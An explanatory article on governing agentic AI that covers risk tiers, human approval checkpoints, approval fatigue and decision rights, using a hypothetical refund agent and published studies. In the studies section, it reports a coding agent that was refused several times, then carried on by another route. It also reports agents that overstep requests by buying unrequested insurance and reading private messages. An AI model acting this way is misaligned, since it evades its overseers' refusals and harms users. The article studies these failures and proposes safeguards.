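Some actions are easy to undo but have consequences that are not. Suppose the refund agent writes "refund approved" in a case note. A clerk can delete the note in seconds, but if another system emails every customer whose case has that note, the retailer has made a written promise, and deleting the note does not withdraw it. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers obligations such as a contract or sale. The scoring scheme in Architecture & Governance Magazine's *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* has separate questions for whether an action can be undone and whether it binds the organisation to outsiders. Engineering might score the note as harmless unless someone from operations mentions the email.

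One remedy is write staging, Safin and Balta's term for having the agent write to a draft that becomes official only when someone or something commits it. This would work for the case note only if the email system ignores drafts.

People can also disagree about whether the same kind of action is reversible. In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, an agent in a public-sector organisation classifies incoming documents and emails them to the responsible unit. Safin and Balta treat the email as reversible because the recipient can correct a misdirected document, whereas IMDA lists sending communications as irreversible. Both judgements are reasonable, since a misdirected email to a colleague is much easier to put right than one to a customer, so a single tier for "sending email" would be too broad.

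The risk of a task can also change while the agent is working on it. Suppose a customer asks for a $30 refund on a phone charger, and the agent starts handling it as a tier 1 claim. Three messages later, the customer mentions that the charger caught fire. The amount is still $30, but the retailer may be selling a dangerous product, and an automatic refund could close the case before anyone there learns about the fire.

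For such cases, Safin and Balta propose escalation, where the agent stops and hands the step to a person if it has low confidence, receives contradictory information or reaches the edge of its remit. This lowers the agent's autonomy only where needed. But it relies on the agent to recognise the problem, and Feng and colleagues consider it an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. The retailer could add a fixed rule that sends any message mentioning fire or injury to staff. The rule would catch the charger case, but it would miss a message that said only that the charger "got really hot and melted". Using both methods is safer than using only one, although too many escalations would leave the service desk with much of the work the agent was meant to remove.

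A model upgrade can make a tier obsolete even if the task stays the same. Suppose the old model gets 8% of the middle band wrong, about seven claims a day, and a new one gets 1% wrong, about one a day. If the average mistake costs $200, expected losses without review fall from $1,440 to $180 a day. Having a clerk review the band costs $225 a day, at $30 an hour. Even if the clerk catches every error, a review that saved a net $1,215 a day with the old model loses $45 a day with the new one.

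The upgrade does not change the answers to Dayos's three questions, which cover the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and the feasibility of review. They leave out likelihood, which IMDA treats as part of risk along with impact. The retailer should add a fourth question, about how often this version of the agent gets this class of claim wrong, and answer it again whenever the model changes. Safin and Balta expect a stronger model to let some tasks move from approval to observation. In their document example, the designers removed the approval step once the classifier was accurate enough, but kept human review for low-confidence items. A model can improve on average and still get worse at one kind of claim, so the retailer should use its own past refunds to test the new model before relaxing any oversight.

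### Autonomy certificates

The retailer's tiers are internal, and customers and business partners cannot easily check them. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Other developers and agents could read it before working with the agent.

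To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a body of evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that issuers could be government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR (which evaluates AI models), or companies. Companies that depend on developers' fees would have a reason to be lenient. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that Singapore plans an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms and a guide to testing agents. Accredited firms might be able to examine autonomy cases, though certifying agents would take much more than accrediting testers.

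Keeping certificates up to date would be difficult. A new tool or environment can change when an agent asks for help, so the developer would have to renew the certificate, with a faster process for minor updates. Since prompts are part of the specification, even a small edit to the refund agent's instructions might need review. Examining every edit would be slow, but an issuer that approved edits without examining them could miss one that removed a request for approval.

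It is also unclear how to measure an agent's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose first running the agent on test tasks without a user, then adding more help in each round until it reaches a set success rate. The help it needed determines its level. This would reveal an agent that always stops for approval, because it could not finish alone. But an agent built to work alone would also need help if it failed half its tasks, so it would get a lower autonomy level for being incompetent. The test therefore partly measures capability, which the level was supposed to exclude. The level can instead be assessed by inspecting the agent's code without running it, but Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that this misses behaviour that appears only in use.

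A certificate would also be weak evidence of how carefully people use the control it describes. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if its user approves whatever it proposes. For the retailer, a certified approval step on a $400 refund is only as effective as the clerk's review of the claim.

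## Checkpoints where a person reviews the agent's work

A checkpoint is a defined point where a person reviews or approves an agent's work, such as when the clerk examines a $400 refund before the retailer issues it. The retailer can also review the agent before launch, watch it during a run, or go through finished cases. These reviews catch different mistakes and require different knowledge, so no single function is suited to all of them.

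| Checkpoint | What reviewers can catch | What they will probably miss | Functions suited to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | A payment account that accepts $500 when the policy says $50 | Behaviour that appears only with real customers | Engineering tests, security attacks, compliance compares limits with policy, product confirms the purpose |
| Before an action | A refund for goods that nobody returned | A pattern across claims that each look reasonable | Operations, with compliance for legal questions |
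| During a run | An agent that repeats the same failed call or wanders from its task | A mistake that takes two seconds | Operations to notice, engineering to stop and repair |
| After the fact | A rising error rate, or different answers to the same claim | The chance to prevent the mistake | Operations for single cases, compliance for patterns |

A review before launch takes the same amount of work whether the agent later handles ten claims or ten thousand, but it covers only the situations that somebody thought to test. A review before each action can stop a particular bad payment, but it adds work with every claim. Watching the agent as it works makes sense for long tasks. An engineer has time to see a coding agent going wrong during an hour-long task, whereas the refund agent may finish a case before a clerk has opened it. Reviewing finished cases comes too late for the customers involved,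 but it lets compliance compare hundreds of decisions and notice, for example, that the agent refuses people who write poor English more often than it refuses others.

### When the agent should stop and ask

IMDA recommends considering human approval for four kinds of action. High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data, making final decisions in fields such as healthcare or law, and anything that might make the organisation liable. Irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Unusual actions include opening a database outside the agent's work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own triggers, such as any purchase above a certain amount.

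Taken literally, the entry for payments would send every refund to a clerk. The retailer has already accepted the losses on claims up to $50 in its risk tiers, so it would apply the payments trigger only to larger claims. The trigger for unusual behaviour could still send a few small claims to a clerk, such as a customer's fourth in a month. Operations should help to define "unusual", because an engineer may not be able to tell from the data alone whether four claims suggest fraud or a bad batch of kettles.

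An approval request should be short and make the risk clear. IMDA advises against showing reviewers long logs or raw data, but suggests including a confidence score or the risk of the action. For example, "Approve refund of $340?" gives a clerk little basis for a decision. The request would be more useful if it added that the courier delivered the parcel, the warehouse has no record of it, and the customer made a similar claim last week.

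The reviewer's options should also suit the decision. A yes or no is enough for access to a database, while a plan may need editing. IMDA suggests that high-risk decisions could require a written justification. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's service for building agents, Bedrock Agents, lets a user either confirm a proposed action or take back control and change its details before it runs. With the second option, a clerk could reduce the $340 refund to $290 because the customer kept one item.

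IMDA recommends denying an action by default if no approver can be reached, or if the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers. For the refund agent, this should mean holding the payment rather than telling the customer that the claim has failed. If the service desk closes for a two-day weekend, 200 held claims above $50 will be waiting on Monday. If the retailer let claims through after 24 hours to reduce this backlog, a customer could avoid review by claiming on a Friday night.

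Tencent, the Chinese technology company, combines several of these ideas in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use. According to IMDA's case study, CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command, a text instruction to the operating system, is permanent for that project or command. Users and organisations can relax the settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems. CodeBuddy also explains to the engineer in plain language what a complex command will do, including its side effects.

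Permanent approval saves a lot of clicking, but the engineer considers a command only once and may never look at its later uses. To address this, Tencent uses software that monitors for suspicious commands and can prompt the engineer again even if they have approved a similar one. IMDA's example of a plain-language explanation reads as the agent's own account ("I'm going to create a full backup of your database"), and an agent that has misunderstood a command could repeat the mistake in its explanation. The case study gives no figures for how often engineers refuse a request.

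### A bank memo and a shortlist

A firm can avoid asking staff to approve many small actions by having the agent produce only a draft. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to read tax submissions, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on the source of a customer's wealth. The agents start work only when a predefined workflow triggers them. Staff review the agents' assessment of the income and financial documents, and designated reviewers approve the final memo. The agents make no decisions about credit, risk or whether to accept the customer.

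The earlier review is valuable because a misread salary would otherwise affect the whole memo. But a reviewer who sees only a tidy draft may notice a wrong number more easily than a missing document, so reviewers also need the original files.

X0PA, which sells recruitment software, has a person review the agent's work at shortlisting and final selection. Recruiters see a matching score and the reasons for each ranking, and they can override the agent. Their training covers the agent's likely failures, such as misreading an unusual career path or misjudging a candidate with little recorded history. Training this specific is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because recruiters can act on it.

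Still, a recruiter who approves a shortlist of ten sees only those ten people. A good candidate ranked eightieth could go unnoticed unless someone also reads a sample of the low-ranked applications. IMDA's accounts of OCBC and X0PA describe where the checkpoints are, but they do not report how often reviewers changed the agents' work, so they don't show how well the checkpoints work.

### Fifty hours of review, or fifty-four minutes

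At three minutes a review, checking all 1,000 refund requests would take 50 hours a day, the work of more than six full-time clerks. Checking only the 100 claims above $50 would take five hours. (With the longer review times used to set the risk tiers, they would take ten hours.)

If the agent pays the other 900 claims automatically, a clerk could check a random 2% of them, or 18 a day, in 54 minutes. If 1% of the payments are wrong, the agent makes nine bad payments a day, or about 50 every 5.6 days. The clerk should find about one of those 50 (18 × 0.01 = 0.18 a day).

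The sample is therefore nearly useless for recovering money, but it is much better at revealing a sudden failure. If a faulty update made 20% of refunds wrong, the chance of at least one appearing in a day's sample would be 1 − 0.8¹⁸, or about 98%. At the usual error rate of 1%, the chance is only about 17%.

Slow deterioration is harder to detect. After 30 days the clerk will have checked 540 refunds and should have found about five errors if the error rate is 1%, or eleven if it has doubled to 2%. But eight errors would be almost equally likely at either rate, so the retailer would need a bigger sample or more time to tell the two apart.

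The retailer could instead review mainly suspicious refunds, such as those between $45 and $50. That would probably turn up more errors per hour, but the results would no longer represent all 900 refunds, so compliance could not quote them as the agent's error rate. A sensible compromise would be to keep the random 18 and add a few chosen cases. The retailer should also sample claims that the agent refuses, because a sample of payments leaves out customers who were wrongly refused.

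One bad refund is still worth investigating. If the agent misread a clause in the returns policy, engineering may be able to search the logs for other cases involving that clause and find many of the remaining 49. But this assumes that the clerk recognises errors, and a clerk who misses half of them would find an error every 11 days.

### How developers review agents in practice

The best descriptions of people reviewing agents come from studies of software development. Developers often set the agent's task, review its work and deal with the consequences themselves. A service desk clerk approves payments under limits chosen by product and compliance, so these studies provide little evidence about how several departments share a checkpoint.

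For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, sometimes watched it run, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched closely, perhaps because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When they noticed a problem during a run, correcting the agent did not work reliably, and one developer had to stop and start again.

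Most of the effort went into reviewing finished code, and the developers used shortcuts to get through it. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, or accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed, or trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Asking for a correction created more work, since the agent might change something else and the developer would have to review everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so that company's habits may have influenced the findings.

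Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, focused on requests for permission. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were more careful with risky requests, and 76.6% gave extra attention to requests to write, to delete or to gain greater privileges.

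In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents during a run, which seems to conflict with the rare monitoring that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe. But the samples differ, a year separates the interviews, and tasks may have become longer. People also remember the times they interrupted an agent more easily than the times they didn't. Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers' own accounts, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

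One developer refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The developer could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed the developer, conclude that a reviewer should be able to reject either one action or a whole approach. For example, if a clerk refuses a $120 refund because the customer never returned the goods, the agent should not respond by proposing three refunds of $40.

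*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) describes teams in which code had become easy to produce and review had become the bottleneck. One software architect estimated that reviewing an AI-assisted implementation took three to four times as long as generating it. The teams responded with more detailed specifications and automated tests, leaving people to judge architecture and long-term maintenance. Stolze and Strässle call this "layered supervision". One engineer thought any relevant rule should be enforced automatically, which would leave reviewers with the questions that software cannot answer.

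This is a plausible way to reduce the load, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers interviewed only five practitioners, and one researcher coded all the interviews. A separate survey provided context, but its 50 respondents came from one institution's alumni network. Nobody measured whether layered supervision let fewer faults through.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop examining them. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. A reviewer can have both, but the remedies differ. Sending fewer requests may help with fatigue, while a reviewer who believes the agent is always right needs to see some of its mistakes.

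Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission requests. This alone doesn't show that they approve requests without checking them, because most requests are probably harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything automatically. But developers may simply have more reasons to reject a plan than a single command, since a plan can be clumsy as well as dangerous.

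Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People who click quickly may have seen more requests, which could explain some of the decline. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. The refusal rate is still low enough to take seriously, although Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used the study to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automated check.

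Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because people also approve bad actions in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants whose approval was needed for every action allowed those seven 40.3% of the time. One of the seven was a phone call to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed and many users might welcome. Without that call, the rate falls to 32%, but the approved actions still include buying unrequested travel insurance and reading private messages.

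Yan also tested a version of IMDA's user-defined triggers. Another 35 participants each set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group received an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for participants who were asked to approve every action, but blocked less overreach. Reducing the number of requests does not guarantee better decisions. The experiment used no real accounts. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

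Better requests seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send summary totals to an auditor, but the agent prepares a file containing the raw invoices and then asks to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request gives no hint of a problem. Each participant used one of four screens:

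| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

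Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, since the adjusted difference from the log was 7.9 percentage points and the 95% interval included zero. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. Participants also found the two fuller screens more demanding. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a clerk would normally see, and a clerk who sees one bad claim in a hundred might well do worse.

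Reviewers can receive too many requests and too little information at the same time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports of agents' mistakes with files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which lets an agent act without asking, and in 31, the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

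### False assurance, and checks on the reviewers

Critics of human approval argue that it can make an organisation feel safer than it is. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites an earlier Anthropic figure, that users approved 93% of requests, as evidence that the human check does not work as intended. Compliance might offer a regulator an approval record, which contains a name and a time, as proof of oversight. If product then argues for a higher refund limit because "a person approves every payment", an ineffective checkpoint has made the agent more dangerous. Attackers could also try to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries, as anticipated in Google DeepMind work cited by *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

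The usual reply is that organisations can supervise the reviewers. IMDA recommends tracking how long reviewers take to respond and the override rate, which is the share of an agent's proposals that they reject or change. Very short response times or a low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving without looking. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', and checking that reviewers have the expertise to judge the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes flagging low-quality approvals, moving people between tasks, and removing incentives to approve by default.

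Review time and override rate are hard to interpret on their own. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the combined consequence decided faster and approved fewer unsafe requests than those who read a log, so a shorter review time can mean that the request was clearer. A low override rate may mean only that the agent makes few errors. The rate is 1% if the agent gets 1% of claims wrong and the clerk catches every error, but it is also 1% if the agent gets 8% wrong and the clerk catches one error in eight.

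This matters for the retailer's 30-day trial, in which the agent could start paying middle-band claims alone if the clerk corrected fewer than 54 of 2,700. Suppose the agent gets 8% of them wrong, which is 216 claims. If the clerk catches errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, the clerk will correct only about 29. The agent would then pass the trial and start paying claims alone because the clerk wasn't checking its work carefully.

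The retailer could guard against this by using Anthropic's method as an audit. Compliance could add two invented bad claims to the queue each day, and engineering could make sure that approving one sends no money. If the clerk caught only eight of the 60 invented claims over 30 days, the estimated number of real errors would be about 218 (29 corrections ÷ (8/60)), and the agent should fail the trial. The estimate is rough, and it works only if the invented claims are about as hard to spot as real ones. The clerk should know that tests take place, but not which claims are tests. A second clerk could also recheck a sample without seeing the first one's decisions, though both might miss the same kind of error.

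The critics are right that an approval record alone is poor evidence of control, which is a reason to measure how many errors reviewers catch before relying on them. IMDA recommends tracking its indicators but reports no trial of whether doing so makes reviewers more careful. If tests show that reviewers catch few errors, a lower limit in the payment system would protect the retailer better than another approval screen.

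### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Another possible remedy is to choose a more experienced reviewer. A rule reported at Amazon in March 2026, which the company denies, would have required senior engineers to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes. Amazon does require peer review, but the peer need not be senior. Because the reports are disputed, they are weak evidence of Amazon's practice, and they don't show whether senior approval works.

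Such a rule would be attractive because a senior engineer is more likely to know that deleting an environment will interrupt a service, but it would also concentrate the work on a few people. The architect gave Stolze and Strässle an estimate that, at its lower end, had review taking three times as long as generation. At that rate, five junior engineers who each spend an hour a day generating code would create 15 hours of daily review. One senior engineer could not do that properly, and would soon have to skim the changes, approve them unread or let them wait.

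## Who decides: dividing authority between functions

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular choice about an agent, such as raising a limit or stopping it. A senior engineer who reviews a change to the refund agent can judge whether the code will work, but experience with code doesn't give anyone the authority to decide whether the retailer should pay larger refunds.

People can take part in a decision without having the right to make it. Suppose the retailer is considering raising the automatic refund limit from $50 to $60, and the product manager for returns makes the decision. She has to consult the service desk but can reject its opinion. An engineer changes the payment settings, and the product manager informs the finance team afterwards. If the higher limit leads to losses, whoever has to explain them is accountable for the result. That could be the product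 manager or, for example, the head of customer service.

Compliance may also have a veto, which is easy to confuse with a right to be consulted. If company policy only requires product to "involve compliance", the product manager may think she just needs an opinion, while the compliance officer thinks he can block the decision.

Companies often record these roles in a RACI (responsible, accountable, consulted and informed) chart. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) uses a single letter for the person who both approves a decision and answers for it. Combining the two is usually sensible, because otherwise an engineer could raise the limit while the head of customer service, who had no power to refuse the change, answered for the losses.

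A chart can also be wrong about who is in control. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies this distinction to work with AI, examining whether employees can act on an AI's output themselves or must send it to a supervisor with formal authority. The distinction also applies to the people who configure agents. An engineer who can edit the payment settings has real authority over the refund limit, even if product has the formal authority.

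### Seven decisions and two published allocations

An agent requires at least seven decisions. Someone has to approve its use, grant access to systems and data, set the risk tier, raise a limit when the business asks, accept the risk that remains after the controls are in place, stop the agent if it goes wrong, and restart it.

Accepting the remaining risk is the easiest of these to overlook. If the agent gets 1% of the 900 small refunds a day wrong and the average mistake costs $25, the retailer loses $225 a day, or about $82,000 a year. Engineering can estimate that figure, but someone with a budget has to accept the loss. IMDA advises organisations to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but doesn't specify who should decide.

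The table below uses the seven decisions to compare IMDA's illustration of how teams might divide the work with how PwC Singapore divides it for its report-drafting agents.

| Decision | IMDA's illustration | PwC Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the use | Leaders define the permitted uses | The use case owner confirms the business need |
| Grant access | Leaders limit the agent's access to data | The AI Factory configures the tools, and the technology risk team advises on access rights |
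| Set the tier | Leaders choose the risk framework, but no team has the job of applying it | The technology risk team supports the assessment |
| Raise a limit | Not named | The AI Factory manages updates through the standard change process |
| Accept the remaining risk | Not named | Not named |
| Stop the agent | Not named | Not named |
| Restart it | Not named | Not named |

IMDA divides responsibility among leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, with no separate group for operations or compliance. A service desk clerk would therefore count as a user, whose listed duties are to use agents responsibly, attend training and report problems. A clerk who noticed that customers were being paid twice could only report it. Compliance might be represented among the leaders, or might have no role. Product teams develop, test and monitor the agent, so the people who want to launch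 it also judge whether it is ready. IMDA recommends halting or terminating agents after serious malfunctions, but doesn't assign that job to a team.

PwC's division gives the technology risk team a say but no stated veto, and makes the use case owner responsible for ensuring appropriate human oversight. This seems reasonable for first drafts, but it would be riskier for an agent that makes payments, because the person who wants the agent could overrule the people who assess it. PwC's broader governance framework may assign the decisions that the case study leaves out.

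### A decision table for the refund agent

The retailer could divide the seven decisions like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Who else must agree | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the use | Chief operating officer | Compliance | Product writes the proposal |
| Grant access | Head of customer service | Security | Engineering |
| Set the tier | Product manager for returns | Compliance | Compliance updates the agent record |
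| Raise the limit | Product manager for returns | Compliance and the head of customer service | Engineering |
| Accept the remaining risk | Chief operating officer | Nobody, but compliance gives written advice | Product and engineering estimate the losses |
| Stop the agent | The service desk supervisor, the engineer on call, security or compliance, each acting alone | Nobody | Whoever decides, with a switch that all four can use |
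| Restart it | Product manager for returns | Engineering, and compliance if customers received wrong answers | Engineering |

The product manager owns the agent and is accountable for its results. The limit can be raised only if the head of customer service agrees, because the agent acts under her authority. The chief operating officer accepts the remaining risk because he oversees both product, which gains from the launch, and the service desk, which deals with the mistakes. He also settles disagreements between product and compliance. Until he does, the existing limit and tier stay in force.

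More people can stop the agent than can restart it or raise its limit. Goujon proposes a similar asymmetry in AAM/5C, his model for company systems in which agents propose actions and separate software checks each one against signed policies. Two people must sign any change that gives agents more freedom, such as a higher ceiling. Either of them can lower a ceiling immediately and notify the others afterwards. Each human role also has a named deputy, so that decisions aren't delayed when someone is away.

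Goujon argues that refusing an action by default creates no new security risk, but it does make customers wait for their money. If requests arrive evenly over a ten-hour day, an unnecessary one-hour stop delays about 100 of them. If a fault is paying every small refund twice, letting the agent run for that hour could cost $4,500 (90 × $50). The retailer can apologise for the delay more easily than it can recover the money, so it makes sense to let a supervisor stop the agent on suspicion alone.

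### An engineer changes 50 to 500

Suppose the number 50 in a configuration file sets both the largest refund the agent can pay and which claims it sends to a clerk. An engineer who wants to shorten the queue at the service desk changes the number to 500. A colleague reviews the edit, and the software passes its tests.

The agent now handles 990 claims a day alone and can pay up to $500 on each, so its maximum daily payout rises from $45,000 to $495,000. Clerks no longer review the 90 claims in the middle band, although product and compliance had agreed to review all of them for 30 days.

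The engineer could argue that this was a technical change, since it altered one value and the code works correctly. Product and compliance would reply that the retailer's potential loss is now eleven times as large, and nobody decided to accept that.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) discusses a similar case from earlier research on company policies, in which a treasurer needs a department head's consent to pay an invoice above $500. That research distinguishes the rule from the IT system that interprets it. For the refund agent, choosing $500 is a policy decision, while typing the new number is technical work. If product, compliance and the head of customer service had already approved $500, the engineer would have been carrying out their decision. If the engineer had moved the number 50 to another file without changing what the agent could do, nobody outside engineering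 would have needed to approve the move.

The type of file being changed is therefore a poor guide to who should decide. IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as "prompt refinements" and a full governance review for material ones such as model updates and "autonomy adjustments". Raising the automatic limit from $50 to $75 is clearly an autonomy adjustment, but if the limit is written in the agent's instructions, an engineer could describe the change as a prompt refinement. The retailer should instead ask whether the change lets the agent do something new or act with less review.

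The agent record might not reveal the edit. Its hash doesn't cover the payment settings, so engineering would have to add them. The retailer could also keep its limits in a separate file, where an increase takes effect only after everyone named in the decision table approves it. This would catch typing errors as well as deliberate changes. It would also slow small adjustments, so the approvers could set a ceiling of, say, $75 and let product choose any limit below it. The payment system would have to enforce the ceiling separately, since otherwise an engineer could raise both numbers in the same edit.

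A company may also let software change the limit. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continuously adjusting an AI's delegated authority as evidence about the AI accumulates. If the refund agent's limit rose by $10 after every month with few errors, no one would approve the individual increases. The people who chose the formula, the error threshold and the maximum would have made the policy decision, so they should be the people who can approve an increase by hand.

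### Checking the people who set the limits

Approval rules work only if nobody can change them without being noticed, and an engineer with administrator rights may be able to. Shariff argues that agents move power within an organisation towards the people who design and configure them. An agent has no ambitions of its own, so it serves whoever controls its objective, its permitted actions and the records it uses to check its permissions. Companies may audit their human approval chains carefully while leaving all three to vendor defaults and individual engineers.

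Shariff recommends that a board risk committee, internal auditors or an outside firm independently audit agent design, because technology leaders should not be the only ones checking agents that their own departments build. He acknowledges that this would limit the power of the chief information officer, a role he has a professional interest in holding.

One of his proposed methods compares the documented approver of past decisions with the person who actually made them. The retailer could take the last 20 changes to its agents' limits and look up who approved each one. If engineers had made six of them without product or compliance, the decision table would be wrong 30% of the time. Before anyone relied on that figure, Shariff would require three confirmations:

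- Someone from the business confirms that the written policy is current.
- An engineer confirms that the logs are complete.
- Compliance, audit or risk confirms that the company's planned use of the result is proportionate.

Shariff has not tested the framework, although he plans a pilot. Audits would also come too late to replace the approvals required before an increase. If the retailer audited its agents every three months, the $500 limit could stay in place for most of a quarter before an audit.

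Goujon proposes a rule for second-line staff that resembles internal audit's. In his model, a Policy Engineer drafts and tests the policies, and a Policy Auditor checks them but "drafts no policy within the scope being controlled". If a compliance officer wrote a rule sending any customer with three claims in 30 days to a clerk, she couldn't audit that rule. She could state what the law requires, leave an engineer to draft the rule, and then audit it. Goujon lets one person hold both roles if the roles cover different areas and the company declares the arrangement. A small retailer with two compliance officers could have each audit the agents whose rules the other helped to write.

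The separation isn't complete, because the Policy Auditor is one of the two people who must sign any change that gives agents more freedom. An auditor who approved the $500 limit may be reluctant to report that it was a mistake. Goujon therefore has internal audit check the auditor's approvals.

The extra roles also cost money. In Goujon's central scenario, the people who govern the agents cost €270,000 a year, or 60% of the total running cost. These figures are assumptions for a large organisation with 500 software components, and the model has no empirical results and is not peer reviewed. Based on these figures, a small company would probably need to combine roles, and should then decide which combinations to forbid.

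### A committee, a veto or the team itself

The retailer's table gives most decisions to one person and requires others to agree. The retailer could instead give them all to a central committee, to compliance or to the team that deploys the agent.

A committee can see all of the company's agents and has authority over several departments, so it could set a single limit for two agents with conflicting refund rules. Bain, a consultancy, recommends AI councils because they let risk and control leaders help choose projects instead of only reviewing finished ones. But a committee's members may know little about refunds, and if it meets monthly, a proposal waits about 15 days on average. That delay is acceptable for approving a new agent but far too long for stopping one.

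The best argument for a compliance veto is that the people who gain from a launch shouldn't be the only judges of its risks. A product manager with a sales target may honestly underestimate how often the agent will be wrong. A veto also gives product a reason to consult compliance early. But a compliance officer may take the blame for an incident and get no credit for the staff hours an agent saves. Bain observes that control teams whose only role is final approval tend to become defensive, asking more questions or playing it safe.

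People may then avoid asking. Akira Bell, chief information officer of the research firm Mathematica, described staff who saw governance as an obstacle at a conference panel reported in TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* She worried most about how they worked around it. The retailer could reduce this risk by requiring compliance to name the law or policy that a proposal would break and to answer within, for example, five working days.

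Giving the deploying team authority lets it act quickly and use its local knowledge. The people who handle returns can spot an unusual pattern of claims and lower a limit the same afternoon. Bain reports that one bank added risk specialists to its product teams, which led to fewer handoffs and faster delivery. Bain gives no figures and doesn't report whether the specialists let more mistakes through. A specialist who works with a team every day might also find it harder to refuse its requests.

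A company may give the technology department all the authority over AI agents because it already controls the systems. Shariff expects business managers in such companies to treat governance as a formality and ignore findings about their own departments. Bell said non-technical leaders sometimes want her both to make AI easy for them and to take responsibility for the risk, which she considers incompatible.

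Bain sells advice on these questions and Bell spoke from experience at one firm, so neither shows which arrangement works best. Still, the arguments suggest dividing authority by type of decision. A committee or senior executive could approve new agents, compliance could veto increases in autonomy, and the team could make changes below an agreed ceiling and stop the agent whenever they see a problem. The retailer's table roughly follows this pattern, with the chief operating officer in place of a committee.

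### What outside rules require

Outside rules require organisations to assign responsibility but mostly leave them to choose the department. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is voluntary, calls for documented roles, responsibilities and lines of communication. It also calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and for organisations to assign responsibility for switching off a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard that companies can seek certification against, requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles. The retailer's table could serve as evidence for both, as could a table that gave every decision to engineering.

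The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued more specific guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. MAS expects boards and senior management to provide oversight with clear accountabilities, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Each institution should also keep an inventory of its AI systems, listing each system's approved modes of use and the people accountable for it, as The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports. Risk assessments should consider how much autonomy a system has. An institution remains accountable even if another company built the AI.

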